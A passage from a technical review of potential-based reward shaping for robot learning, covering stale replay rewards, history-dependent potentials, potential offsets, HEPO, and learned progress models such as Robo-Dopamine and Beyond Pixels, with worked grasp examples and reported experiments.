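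Their own method lets the extra reward influence the return and adjusts that reward only where it would change which action is better. The learner keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the extra reward. If an action is worse than the current policy on the task reward, the program lowers the extra reward just enough to keep the action worse overall. If the action is at least as good, the program raises the extra reward where necessary to keep the action at least as good overall.

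For an arm that is hovering for a bonus worth 10 in total, with p = 0.1, the program would add 9.9 to the reward for an attempt, making both actions worth 10. Once the arm switches to attempting, the program keeps the value of hovering slightly below that of attempting. Until then the two actions are tied, so the arm could go on hovering. The proof rules this out by assuming that the learner doesn't settle on a policy when a small change would be no worse now and strictly better once adopted.

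The method doesn't need episodes to end, and it allows extra rewards that depend on later actions. However, it needs good value estimates, which are hard to get early in training. A variant that phased in the correction performed best in Montezuma's Revenge, and it was the only one for which Forbes and colleagues report a significant improvement over the plain exploration bonus (p = 0.038). For a robot, the weak point is likely to be the value estimate for an action it has rarely tried. If the learner wrongly ranks attempting a grasp below hovering, the program will preserve that ranking.

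### Old rewards in a replay buffer

Many robot learning systems store past steps in a replay buffer and sample them repeatedly, which is often essential because real robot time is expensive. Reusing these steps causes problems when the potential changes, because the buffer still holds rewards computed from an older version.

Suppose a progress model first gave the arm a score of 0.5 when it was beside the object, and retraining raised that score to 0.9. The buffer holds hovering steps from before the retraining and grasp attempts from after it. An attempt is therefore worth p − 0.9, while the value of hovering depends on what the program does with the old steps.

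| Treatment of the stored hovering steps | Reward per step | Hovering for ever | Attempt is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old reward | −0.005 | −0.5 | p is above 0.4 |
| Update only the potential on arrival | +0.391 | +39.1 | Never |
| Update both potentials | −0.009 | −0.9 | p is above 0 |

Updating only the arrival term is the worst choice, and an easy mistake if the program has saved the old Φ(s) to avoid running the model twice. Bahrpeyma points out that this breaks the cancellation and that no version of the theorem covers it. Keeping the old rewards can also break the cancellation, even though each was correct when the robot earned it. The learner combines steps from different periods, so the potential that one step adds on arrival may differ from the one that the next step subtracts.

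Recomputing both terms with the current model restores the ordinary guarantee until the model is next retrained. To do this, the program has to store the states or images themselves and calculate the shaping reward when it samples a step. Each retraining then shifts the correct values. In the example, the value of every action beside the object drops by 0.4, and the learner has to learn the new values before its choices are reliable again. Bahrpeyma describes this as solving a sequence of different problems, and notes that the theory doesn't cover how well a learner will keep up. Retraining less often gives the learner more time to adjust.

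Published methods don't always specify which treatment they use. Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from a vision-language model's preferences between trajectories and cite the 2012 theorem to argue that periodic updates preserve the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma could not tell from their description whether they recompute one term or both, and so left their claim of invariance unconfirmed.

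### Progress that depends on the path

Some progress estimates depend on how the robot reached its present state. A model that takes the last few seconds of video as input may score the same arm position differently depending on the movement that led to it. The potential is then a function of the history h, and the shaping reward is γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), where h′ is the history one step later. The terms still cancel along any single run, so from a given history onwards they add up to −Φ(h), whatever the robot does next.

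The guarantee therefore holds for a robot that uses its whole history, but a robot that sees only its present state can still misjudge its actions. Suppose an arm can approach an object from the left or the right, and both approaches end in the same position with the same chance of success. The model scores that position 0.9 after the left approach and 0.5 after the right. If the arm has used both equally often, its value estimate for the position reflects the average score of 0.7. Temporal-difference learning then credits the left approach with 0.99 × (0.9 − 0.7), or about 0.2, too much and the right approach with about 0.2 too little.

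The left approach now looks 0.4 better than the right, though the two are equal under the task reward. Further training doesn't correct this. As the arm comes to prefer the left, the average score rises towards 0.9 and the left approach stops looking better than it is, but the right comes to look 0.4 worse than it is, so the gap stays the same. Even if the right approach worked more often, by up to 40 percentage points, the arm would still choose the left.

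Learning from the returns of complete episodes would avoid this error, because the extra 0.4 that the left approach receives on arrival is subtracted in full on the next step. The alternative is to give the policy and its value estimate the information that the progress model uses. Under Bahrpeyma's analysis, a summary of the video is enough if it determines the potential and if the summary's next value depends only on the present situation and action.

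Such a summary can be a single number, as in the improvement-only reward of Azimi and colleagues. That reward is the change in the arm's best score so far, which makes the best score a potential that depends on history, although the reward leaves out the discount factor. Two arms in the same position can have different best scores, so moving closer to the block may earn a reward for one but not the other. Adding the best score to the policy's inputs would let the robot tell the two cases apart.

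## What invariance does not promise about learning

Policy invariance means that shaping doesn't change which policies have the highest return, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner will find one of them in the time available. An arm trained with a faultless potential can still end up hovering, and a designer who blames the reward for this will try to fix the wrong problem.

### Two arms that hover

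An arm may hover instead of grasping because hovering gives the highest return, or because training never found the grasp, which would have given a higher one. The two cases look alike on video, but the designer can tell them apart by comparing the hovering policy with one that grasps, such as a scripted motion or a person steering the arm. The shaped reward of each is added up using the discount factor and episode endings from training. If hovering scores higher, the reward has changed the optimum, and more training will only make the hovering steadier. If grasping scores higher, the learner is stuck on a worse policy.

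In the grasp example with p = 0.1, the comparison comes out like this:

| Training reward | Hover for ever | Attempt at once | Why an arm would hover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward plus 0.1 per step of hovering | 10 | 0.1 | Hovering pays most |
| Task reward plus shaping with Φ = 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.8 | The learner is stuck |
| Task reward alone | 0 | 0.1 | The learner is stuck |

Invariance solves only the arm's problem in the first row. In the other two rows, the reward already ranks the behaviours correctly, so the arm needs better exploration, an easier starting position or a more helpful potential.

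The hovering run in this test has to be long. With Φ = 0.9, a hundred steps of hovering add up to only −0.57, which still scores higher than an attempt, and hovering scores lower only from step 219. The grasp should also match the arm's own skill. If success keeps earning 1 per step and hovering earns 0.1, a demonstrator who never misses will make the reward look sound, but hovering is still the better choice for an arm that succeeds one time in a hundred. Scoring the arm's own attempts would reveal this, but the designer needs 29 attempts at p = 0.1 for a 95% chance of seeing even one success, and about 300 at p = 0.01.

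A learner can get stuck even when its reward is not shaped. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to carry a box to a point in the air, with a reward of −1 at every step until the box was there. They could not train any policy for this task until they started half of the episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. Later they found that putting some of the targets on the table was enough. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the task without the recorded state, and hindsight replay failed every time.

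### Potentials that point the wrong way

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the ranking of policies stays the same whether or not the potential is correct. The theorem therefore does not prevent a potential from sending the search in the wrong direction.

A potential that discourages a necessary movement is usually based on distance to the object. Suppose the gripper is 1 cm from an object but turned the wrong way, and has to back off to 10 cm to turn. SAPIEN's reaching formula, used as a potential, drops from 0.90 to 0.24. If the retreat takes ten steps, its shaping rewards add up to −0.68, compared with −0.09 for staying put for ten steps. The arm recovers the loss when it moves back in, and also earns the task reward if the grasp works, but a learner that has never completed the manoeuvre has experienced only the loss.

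Obstacles have the same effect. If a cup stands behind a low wall and the gripper is pressed against the near side, 5 cm away in a straight line, the formula gives 0.54. Getting over the wall may take the gripper 15 cm from the cup, where the formula gives 0.10. The task reward alone doesn't guide the arm over the wall, but it doesn't discourage the detour either, so this potential could well be worse than none. A better potential would measure distance along a path that clears the wall, or treat the turned gripper as a separate stage with a higher potential than the bad position close to the object.

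Even a potential that doesn't depend on geometry can slow learning. In the grasp example with Φ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, suppose Q-learning starts the values of hovering and attempting at zero and uses a step size of 0.1. Each step of hovering lowers its estimated value by at most 0.0009. That estimate has to fall below −0.8 before the arm permanently prefers attempting, which takes about 2,200 steps of hovering, or a minute and a half of robot time. With the task reward alone, the arm would prefer attempting from its first success onwards, after about ten attempts on average.

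*RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping reinforcement learners within safety rules, reports a more damaging case in a grid world. The potential was computed automatically from a reward machine, a diagram of the stages of a task. One learning algorithm became slightly unstable and settled on a suboptimal policy, while another collapsed to the safest policy available, which earned no task reward. A different shaping scheme, based on cycles through the task, helped both algorithms, so the environment was not simply too hard for them.

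### How far ahead the learner must look

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward horizon to explain what makes one shaping reward more useful than another. The reward horizon is the number of steps a learner must look ahead before the rewards it collects identify the best first action. It is one when the immediate reward is enough, and may be the whole episode when the learner gets no useful feedback until it succeeds.

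They also give a simple algorithm whose learning time they can bound. It goes through the states that a good policy visits and, in each one, tries every plan over the reward horizon until it can identify the best one with high confidence. The learning time does not depend on how many other states exist, but it grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and predictable outcomes, there are 2 plans for a horizon of one step, 1,024 for ten, and about a billion for thirty.

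This idea explains the slow learning in the grasp example. Under the task reward alone, the horizon is one step, because an attempt earns 0.1 on average and hovering earns nothing. With Φ = 0.1, it is still one step. With Φ = 0.9, hovering looks better over any window shorter than 219 steps, so the horizon is 219 steps, or almost nine seconds. The designer added the potential to make useful feedback arrive sooner, but this one delays it. Laud later described the ideal shaping reward as the "opportunity value" of an action, meaning how much better off the agent is in the state it reaches than in the one it left. This always gives a horizon of one step and amounts to using V\* as the potential.

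Laud and DeJong trained a simulated two-legged walker with ordinary Q-learning, in episodes of about 30 actions. They kept the same shaping function throughout and varied the delay before the walker received the shaping reward. The table gives the number of episodes before the average distance walked reached 11 metres, averaged over ten runs.

| Shaping reward arrives | Episodes to reach 11 m |
|---|---|
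| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

The growth is much slower than the exponential bound, which applies to a different algorithm. Delay may not explain all of the growth, because the walker received the average of the shaping rewards at the end of each interval rather than their sum, so schedules with longer intervals also delivered less shaping in total.

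*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how much of the environment a learner can ignore. It starts from UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and so explores everywhere until it has evidence to stop. The paper gives the algorithm a rough estimate of V\* and a factor β such that the true value never exceeds β times the estimate. The algorithm uses the estimate to scale its exploration bonuses and to cap the values it computes.

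Much of the benefit comes from the cap. Suppose the best return from the present state is 0.5, and one action leads into a region where the estimate is 0.2. If β is 1.5, the cap limits values in that region to 0.3, so after a few visits the learner drops the action, along with every state it could reach only that way. If β is 3, the cap is 0.6, and the learner has to explore the region. Gupta and colleagues prove that the fastest-growing part of the accumulated shortfall in return during training depends only on the states that remain.

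Their experiments used small mazes, with estimates made by multiplying V\* by random factors. The gain was large in a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and half the maze was irrelevant. It was much smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Very inaccurate estimates hindered learning in the corridors, which offer few routes to the goal, but did little harm in an open grid until the errors became extreme.

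None of this is strictly potential-based shaping, because the estimate is used in bonuses and caps, not as an added reward. The condition on β still helps in thinking about the gripper that has to back off. If the retreated position scores 0.24 but is really worth 0.9, β must be almost 4, and the cap then rules out very little. One badly underrated state on the right path therefore makes the estimate much less useful everywhere else.

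### Scale and offset

Adding a constant to a potential changes no ranking if the terminal values stay at zero, but it can reverse the sign of individual rewards, and those are all a learner has to go on at first. With γ = 0.99, progress from 0.900 to 0.905 earns

0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900 = −0.004

so the arm loses reward for moving forward. Discounting takes away about 0.009 per step at this height, and a gain of 0.005 doesn't cover it. At 40 milliseconds per step, the arm would have to finish the last tenth of the task in under half a second to earn positive shaping rewards. That is a poor incentive for the part of a grasp that needs the most care.

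Now subtract 1 from the potential everywhere except after the end. The same movement, from −0.100 to −0.095, earns

0.99 × (−0.095) + 0.100 = +0.006

Progress again earns a positive shaping reward, but now so does hovering at a potential of −0.1, which earns 0.001 per step, and so does retreating slowly enough. The ranking of policies doesn't change. Hovering forever has a total discounted value of 0.1 and attempting has a value of 0.1 + p, so attempting is still better by exactly p.

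Müller and Kudenko work out the general rule in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If Q-learning starts every estimate at the same number Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if

shaped reward > (1 − γ) × Q₀

A designer wants steps towards the goal to land above this line and all other steps below it. Since shaping is equivalent to a choice of starting values, as Wiewiora showed, changing the offset can correct a mismatch without touching the starting values themselves. To add b to every ordinary reward, the designer adds b/(γ − 1) to the potential. Subtracting 1 at γ = 0.99 corresponds to b = 0.01. Their recommended value is

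b = (1 − γ) × Q₀ − r

where r is the task reward for an ordinary step.

A grid-world experiment tested this with γ = 0.95, starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, the learner reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps when the offset matched the starting value, but not otherwise. The potential contained a complete solution to the task in every case, so the failures came only from the offset.

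The fix has a drawback at the end of an episode, where the potential must stay at zero. In a second version of the grid, each step gave a reward of −1. With Q₀ = 0, the matching offset lowers the potential by 20, so every ending, including a timeout, gives 20 more reward than it would without the offset. Some runs learned the task very quickly, but others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out and never learned the task within the training budget.

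For a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with value estimates starting at zero, Müller and Kudenko find that the potential should stay between 0 and 1. Suppose a designer multiplies the grasp example's potential by ten to strengthen the guidance. The last step of a successful grasp then gives a reward of 1 − 9 = −8, while a step of hovering gives −0.09. Success is still the better choice, because hovering forever gives a return of −9, but a learner's first success will lower its value estimate for grasping.

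No offset to the potential gives every small step a reward with the right sign. Tiny gains earn negative rewards when the potential is positive, and tiny losses earn positive rewards when it is negative. According to the paper, the trouble with positive potentials comes at the start of an episode, but by its own inequality the gain needed rises with the potential, so the trouble is worst near the goal. The paper's partial remedy is a potential that grows exponentially with progress. If Φ is 32 raised to the power of the progress score, any gain in the score above about 0.003 per step earns a positive reward at γ = 0.99, wherever the arm is. Dividing this potential by 32 brings it back within the bounds on scale without changing that threshold.

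They also tested offsets with DQN, which stores its action values in a neural network. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, offsets with b at or below zero helped the learner reach a better policy sooner than it did without shaping, and positive offsets ruined learning. In the Mountain Car task, the potential was partly wrong. An underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and they used its speed as the potential, which penalises slowing down even when the car has to turn round. The car still learned to reach the top reliably with b = 0 or 1, and did best with b = 1, which cancels the penalty of 1 per step. A flawed potential can evidently help if the learner looks far enough ahead to see beyond its errors, which here last only as long as the car takes to change direction.

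### Early tests on simulated robots

In 2017, the case for shaping in manipulation looked weak. Andrychowicz and colleagues cited the Lego-stacking project, with its five carefully weighted reward terms, as an example of what they wanted to avoid. They proposed hindsight replay instead and introduced it with a puzzle in which the agent flips bits one at a time to match a target string. Standard DQN solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits, and DQN with hindsight replay solved it for up to 50. Using a shaped reward equal to the negative squared distance to the target also solved the puzzle.

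Shaping did less well on the robot tasks that Andrychowicz and colleagues simulated. An arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper had to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, or pick up a box and place it. The learner used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous motor commands. With hindsight replay, it performed better on a binary reward than on shaped ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues took this as a sign that shaped rewards often compromise on what people care about, which is whether the task succeeds. But hindsight replay suits these tasks particularly well, since it can treat any place where the box comes to rest as a goal. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks where failures are harder to reinterpret, such as assembling parts.

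Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They taught a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds, using PPO and 4,096 copies of the robot in parallel. The baseline reward covered speed, turning rate, smoothness and safety limits. They added three shaping terms to it, for an upright body, a standing height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. One version rewarded the robot with the value of each term at every step, and the other with the change in that value. They ran each version ten times.

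All versions learned to run within 1,000 training iterations, about half an hour of computing. Potential-based shaping reached a slightly higher baseline return slightly sooner. The larger difference was in consistency. The variance between runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct shaping and 2.025 with the baseline alone. The weight of each shaping term was then varied from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Direct shaping at high weights made the robot pursue the shaping terms at the expense of running. A large reward for staying upright was particularly harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The weight mattered far less with potentials.

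In the baseline runs, which had no shaping, the learner also got stuck in a gait it had adopted early. The robot ran with its legs turned inward, probably because this helped it avoid falling early in training, and it often fell in fast turns later. Both kinds of shaping straightened the legs. The robots trained with potentials earned more on the baseline reward than the robots trained on that reward alone, so the inward gait did not maximize the baseline reward.

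Jeon and colleagues found that discounting inside the shaping term made learning unstable, so they set γ to 1 there and kept it at 0.99 in the learner. This removes the sign problem, because any gain in the score now earns a positive reward. It also gives up the theorem's strict invariance, because the undiscounted change in score equals potential-based shaping plus 1% of the direct reward at each step. The robot did not seem to optimise for this small extra reward, since its average height was 0.639 metres, well above the target, compared with 0.596 under direct shaping.

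### A constraint in place of invariance

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that invariance is the wrong goal. Designers add a dense reward because they want a better policy than the task reward alone will produce, but invariance guarantees only that the extra reward won't change which policy is optimal. In the conference version of the paper, they grant that an invariant method finds the best policy given infinite experience, but argue that a biased reward may well produce a better policy when experience is limited.

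They propose to require improvement over a reference policy. If J is a policy's return on the task reward, H its return on the dense reward, and π_H a policy trained on the dense reward alone, the aim is to

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO) trains a main policy and a reference policy at the same time. Each collects half of the experience, and both learn from all of it. The main policy trains on the dense reward plus (1 + α) times the task reward. The weight α starts at zero, rises while the main policy does worse on the task than the reference policy, and falls while it does better, though never below zero. The designer therefore doesn't have to balance the two rewards by hand.

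The HEPO experiments covered 29 simulated tasks. Twenty involved two dexterous hands, and the rest included walking, flying and single-arm manipulation. Most of the manipulation tasks had a binary task reward, and every task also had a dense reward already engineered by experts. The table below shows returns on the task reward, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the dense reward scores 1. The figures average the middle half of all runs, with five runs per task. EIPO is an earlier method with a similar constraint, but it only requires the policy to match one trained on the task reward. HuRL changes the weight of the dense reward on a schedule.

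| Training method | Task return |
|---|---|
| HEPO | 1.13 |
| Dense reward alone | 0.98 |
| Dense reward plus task reward | 0.84 |
| HuRL | 0.70 |
| EIPO | 0.27 |
| Task reward alone | 0.17 |
| Task reward plus potential-based shaping | 0.02 |

Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping in the experiment. The invariance guarantee concerns the ranking of policies, so a learner that fails to reach the best policy doesn't disprove it, and Lee, Hong and Agrawal are wrong to conclude that the guarantee "rarely holds in practice". The experiment does show that mechanically converting a good dense reward into a potential can lose nearly all of the reward's benefit.

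Part of the reason may be that the baseline used the dense reward itself as the potential, although experts had tuned that reward to be given directly at every step. For example, the dense reward for making a four-legged robot run includes a term for the change in progress since the last step, so rewarding the change in that term rewards acceleration rather than running. The same reward also penalizes motor effort, which depends on the action and so falls outside the 1999 theorem. The sign problem may have contributed too, since the baseline kept the γ that Jeon and colleagues had to remove from the shaping term. Their humanoid could also learn to run without shaping, whereas a hand that gets no reward until it opens a bottle needs shaping to find its first success.

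A second experiment used less polished rewards. Twelve graduate students each wrote a dense reward for an arm opening a cabinet, revising it after watching the results. Half developed theirs with HEPO and half with ordinary PPO, and Lee, Hong and Agrawal then trained both methods on all twelve final versions. On a scale where 1 is the result with the experts' reward, HEPO scored 0.94, PPO on the dense reward alone 0.44, and potential-based shaping 0.00. HEPO was ahead on nine of the twelve rewards. It seems to have been less sensitive to badly chosen weights. On one reward that gave the motor-effort penalty a weight of 1, compared with 7.5 in the expert version, PPO scored 0.30 and HEPO 1.68.

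HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy, as its designers acknowledge, and the grasp example shows one way it can fail. Suppose the dense reward is 0.1 for each step of hovering. The reference policy hovers for ever, so its task return is zero and any policy satisfies the constraint. The main policy can earn 10 by hovering or p by attempting the grasp, so it hovers too, and α stays at zero. The constraint helps only if the dense reward leads the reference policy to do the task at least some of the time. The students' twelve rewards fit this pattern. HEPO's score correlated at 0.9 with the score from the dense reward alone. On the four rewards where the dense reward alone scored zero, HEPO scored 0.07 once and zero three times. Two of the three rewards on which HEPO scored zero had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

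## Learned progress models as potentials in manipulation

In experiments by Lee, Hong and Agrawal, potential-based shaping failed when the potentials were functions that experts had written as per-step rewards. A score that rises from 0 to 1 as the task advances is a more natural potential, and a progress model can supply one. Most progress models are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Researchers train such a model to output a number when given images from an attempt and a description of the task. *Robo-Dopamine* used such a model as the potential for training real robots.

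### Teaching a model to measure progress

The training data came from about 3,400 hours of video, with more than 100,000 demonstrations of over 350 tasks. About 60% of the images came from real robots, 26% from first-person video of people, and 13% from simulators. Annotators marked the key moments that divide each demonstration into subtasks. A program then picked the same number of images from each subtask, numbered them from 0 to M, and gave image i a progress value of i/M. Every subtask covers an equal share of the scale, so a one-second insertion adds as much progress as a ten-second reach.

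The model does not learn to state this number directly. It sees the start and the goal of the task, plus a "before" and an "after" set of images from up to three cameras, and estimates how far the task moved between them. A gain counts as a share of the progress that remained, and a loss as a share of the progress already made:

gain = [ Φ(after) − Φ(before) ] / [ 1 − Φ(before) ]

loss = [ Φ(after) − Φ(before) ] / Φ(before)

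Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 is a change of +50%, and moving back is −33%. A chain of such estimates always stays between 0 and 1, whereas seven absolute gains of 0.15 would add up to 1.05. The labels for lost progress come from the same demonstrations with the two images in reverse order. Reversed demonstrations are an imperfect substitute for real failures, because a dropped object does not retrace the path it took when the hand lifted it.

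Two images picked at random from a demonstration usually show a small gain, so the sampling program spreads the training pairs evenly over the range of gains and losses. About 5% of the pairs are nearly identical images labeled zero. These pairs matter when the arm hovers, because the model outputs whole percentages. If it output +1% at every step for a motionless arm with a score of 0.5, the chained score would climb to 0.82 in 100 steps.

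To limit such drift, *Robo-Dopamine* averages three estimates:

- The incremental estimate chains the changes from one moment to the next. It picks up small movements but accumulates errors.
- The forward estimate compares the present images with the start of the task.
- The backward estimate compares them with the goal, and is most sensitive near the end.

The incremental part makes the score depend on how the arm reached its current position, which can mislead a learner that observes only that position. The researchers fine-tune the model on a single human demonstration before training a robot on a new task.

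### Robo-Dopamine on simulated and real robots

The robot's reward at each step is the standard potential-based form added to a success reward:

reward = success + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the same progress model labels success as 1 or 0. The table compares the full reward with the success reward alone, and with imitating 50 demonstrations without reinforcement learning. The episode counts show how long each method took to reach 80% of its own final success rate.

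| Training method | Success, 10 simulated tasks | Episodes | Success, 8 real tasks | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Success reward alone | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| With potential-based shaping | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

In simulation, the shaped reward and the success reward alone led to about the same final success rate, but shaping took about 30% fewer episodes. This pattern is expected if shaping speeds up learning without changing the best policy. The gap was much larger on the real tasks, which included fitting a block over four pegs, capping a pen and zipping a bag. With shaping, the robots reached 76% success after 150 episodes, while with the success reward alone they needed 183 episodes to reach 54%. The episode counts understate the gap because they are measured to a different success rate for each method.

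It is unclear whether both sides of the real-robot comparison used the same learning algorithm. The main text pairs the shaped reward with Cal-QL and the baseline with ConRFT, but the appendix says the team's own robot experiments used ConRFT, which it describes as a variant of Cal-QL. ConRFT starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and lets a person correct unsafe actions during training, so the progress model was not the robots' only source of guidance.

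Removing policy-invariant shaping reduced success the most in an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, on three of the real tasks. Average success fell from 85.0% with the full method to 41.3%, and *Robo-Dopamine* reports that the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and then stalled. Success was between 62.5% and 70.0% when the method used only one of the three estimates, and 63.2% without fine-tuning on one demonstration.

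The paper does not specify which reward the ablated robots received. The appendix analyses one faulty alternative, the plain gain Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which rewards stalling because it leaves out the discount. The main text links the stalled robots to that analysis, so they most likely trained on the plain gain. It is unclear whether they also kept the reward of 1 for success, and this greatly affects the incentive to stall.

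Suppose an arm at a progress of 0.9 tries to insert a block, and a miss sets it back to 0.5 for 25 steps. At γ = 0.98, the value used on the real robots, a miss lowers the discounted sum of plain gains by about 0.16, and a successful insertion adds 0.1. Stalling then gives a higher return unless the insertion works at least 61% of the time. If success also brings the task reward, the arm should keep trying as long as the insertion works at least 13% of the time. The fall to 41.3% is therefore easier to explain if the plain gain was the robots' only reward.

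If all eight real tasks averaged 95.2% and three of them averaged 85.0%, the other five would have to average 101%, so the ablation must have come from separate runs. If those runs were shorter, slower learning could explain part of the drop. The ablation is still the best evidence from real robots that the form of a progress reward matters, but it does not settle whether stalling earned more reward than finishing or whether the robots simply got stuck.

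### When the score is wrong

A progress model will sometimes give a high score to a situation unlike any in its training data, and a robot that explores widely will tend to find such situations. Suppose an arm moves from a state scored at 0.5 to a pose scored at 0.95, perhaps one where the gripper blocks the camera. If the robot receives the score as a reward at every step, staying there is worth 95 at γ = 0.99, against 1 for success. If the score is used as a potential, moving there gives a reward of 0.44 and each further step gives −0.0095. Finishing the task is still the better choice, as policy invariance guarantees, but the discounted total stays positive for 63 steps, which is long enough to delay a learner that has never completed the task.

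*Robo-Dopamine* offers an optional safeguard. Its forward and backward estimates tend to agree in familiar situations and diverge in unfamiliar ones, so the program measures their disagreement relative to their average and gives each update the weight

w = exp( −α × disagreement² )

The simulated experiments use α = 20. At that value, estimates of 0.72 and 0.68 give a weight of 0.94, and the score updates almost as usual. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 give a weight of about 0.001, and the score barely changes. The safeguard fails when both estimates are wrong in the same direction. An arm that knocks the object somewhere unfamiliar may also keep the score it had before, even if it has lost progress.

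Videos of successful attempts are a poor test of whether a progress model's score will stay reliable in training, when most attempts fail. Researchers nonetheless often judge models by whether the score rises steadily through such videos. *Beyond Pixels* tested several models on successful attempts alone and on ranking a mixture of successful, partly successful and random ones. The scores of an earlier model, Video-Language Critic, had a correlation of 0.86 with elapsed time on the successes, but its ranking of the mixture had a correlation of only 0.01 with the correct order. A model can evidently learn what a successful video looks like at each moment without learning what failure looks like.

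In this harder kind of test, each model had to classify 60 recorded attempts at each of three tasks as successful, partly successful or failed. A third of the attempts belonged to each category. The *Robo-Dopamine* model was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for both GPT-5 and a version of *Robo-Dopamine* limited to one camera. Two earlier progress models scored 37.2% and 33.9%, hardly better than the 33.3% that comes from giving every attempt the same label. These earlier models used a single camera and often lost track of the object when the hand covered it.

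While one trained policy was inserting a block, the researchers also moved the target board by hand. The arm missed and the score dropped sharply, then rose again as the arm realigned the block and finished. A potential needs to fall like this when the robot loses progress. If the score had stayed high after the miss, the shaping reward would not have rewarded the robot for recovering.

### A potential from five demonstrations

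A model that learns from pixels may fail when someone moves the camera or swaps the object. *Beyond Pixels* avoids this by computing the potential from the positions of tracked points. A person or an object detector marks the gripper, the object and the target once for each type of task. Software then finds the same regions at the start of every episode and tracks points on them in three dimensions. GPT-4.1 writes a short program that turns the points' positions into a progress score, and an optimiser tunes the program's thresholds and weights.

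Five demonstrations are enough for this search. It favours programs whose scores match the stages of the task, rise over time, and give a non-negative shaping reward at as many steps as possible. The third criterion addresses the problem from the previous section, where slow progress at a high potential earned a negative reward. When the researchers replaced the written program with a neural network, the correlation with time on successful attempts rose from 0.97 to 0.99, but the ranking score on mixed attempts fell from 0.80 to 0.60. A short program apparently generalizes to failures better than a network trained only on successes.

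With this reward, simulated arms reached 96% success on four simple tasks and 42% on four difficult ones, where the best alternative reached just over half that rate. A real arm was then trained for an hour on each of three tasks. The table shows its successes out of 20 attempts after 20, 40 and 60 minutes of training. ReWiND is an earlier learned progress reward.

| Task | Success reward alone | ReWiND | *Beyond Pixels* |
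|---|---|---|---|
| Open a hinged box | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Insert a peg | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Unscrew a light bulb | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 9 |

The same potential worked on altered versions of the box task. After 30 minutes of training on each version, the arm succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the box moved by 10 cm in each direction, 15 with the camera turned by nearly 45 degrees, and 17 and 18 with two different boxes. ReWiND succeeded in 0, 2, 0 and 0 attempts, respectively. These comparisons are better evidence about the quality of the score than about the form of the reward, because the two methods differ in both.

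*Beyond Pixels* also changes the form of potential-based shaping, to address what it calls potential collapse. An arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment ends at a low potential, so its shaping rewards add up to nearly the same total as if it had never grasped anything. The proposed solution adds a second potential Ψ, which depends on the highest milestone m the arm has reached so far:

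F = γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)

Since the highest milestone reached never goes down, dropping the object does not remove this part of the reward. The paper proves that the optimal policy stays the same if the state includes the milestone.

However, the milestone rewards cancel too. If the program sets all potentials to zero when the episode ends, as invariance requires, the last step subtracts everything that Ψ has added. An arm that dropped the object then has the same total as one that never lifted it, which is the problem the milestones were meant to fix. If the program leaves Ψ in place, an arm that drops the object on step 100 keeps 37% of its milestone reward at γ = 0.99, but Grześ showed that this leftover can change the best policy. The proof concerns episodes that never end, so this choice does not arise in it. Milestones may still help within an episode by reducing the immediate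 penalty for a drop.

An ablation on two simulated tasks, pulling a lever and inserting a peg from the side, comes close to testing the form of the reward directly. It used the same kind of learned score in three ways: as an ordinary potential, as a reward given directly at every step, and with the milestones added. *Beyond Pixels* describes training as unstable with the ordinary potential, and as steadier and faster with the milestone version. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a theoretically safe reward can be hard to learn from. The experiment compares learning curves and does not test whether an exploit would increase the return under any of the three rewards, so the claim to eliminate reward hacking "by construction" rests on the proof.

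The researchers point out a weakness that milestones do not fix. An arm with a jammed peg, like the gripper that had to back off and turn, loses reward while it pulls the peg partly out to try again, because the first potential falls and the second stays constant. Tasks whose steps can be done in several orders cause a similar problem. If all five demonstrations attach the legs of a table in the same order, the potential will register any other order as a lack of progress.

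### Scores paid at every step

Other recent systems pay the progress score directly and try to make the score itself harder to exploit. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, had a vision-language model divide 30 demonstration videos per task into K stages. They then trained one network to recognise the current stage and another to estimate progress within it. At each step, the robot earns

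reward = stage / K + progress within the stage / K

and 1 on success. Stages count from zero, so an arm that is 60% of the way through the last of four stages earns 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.9 per step.

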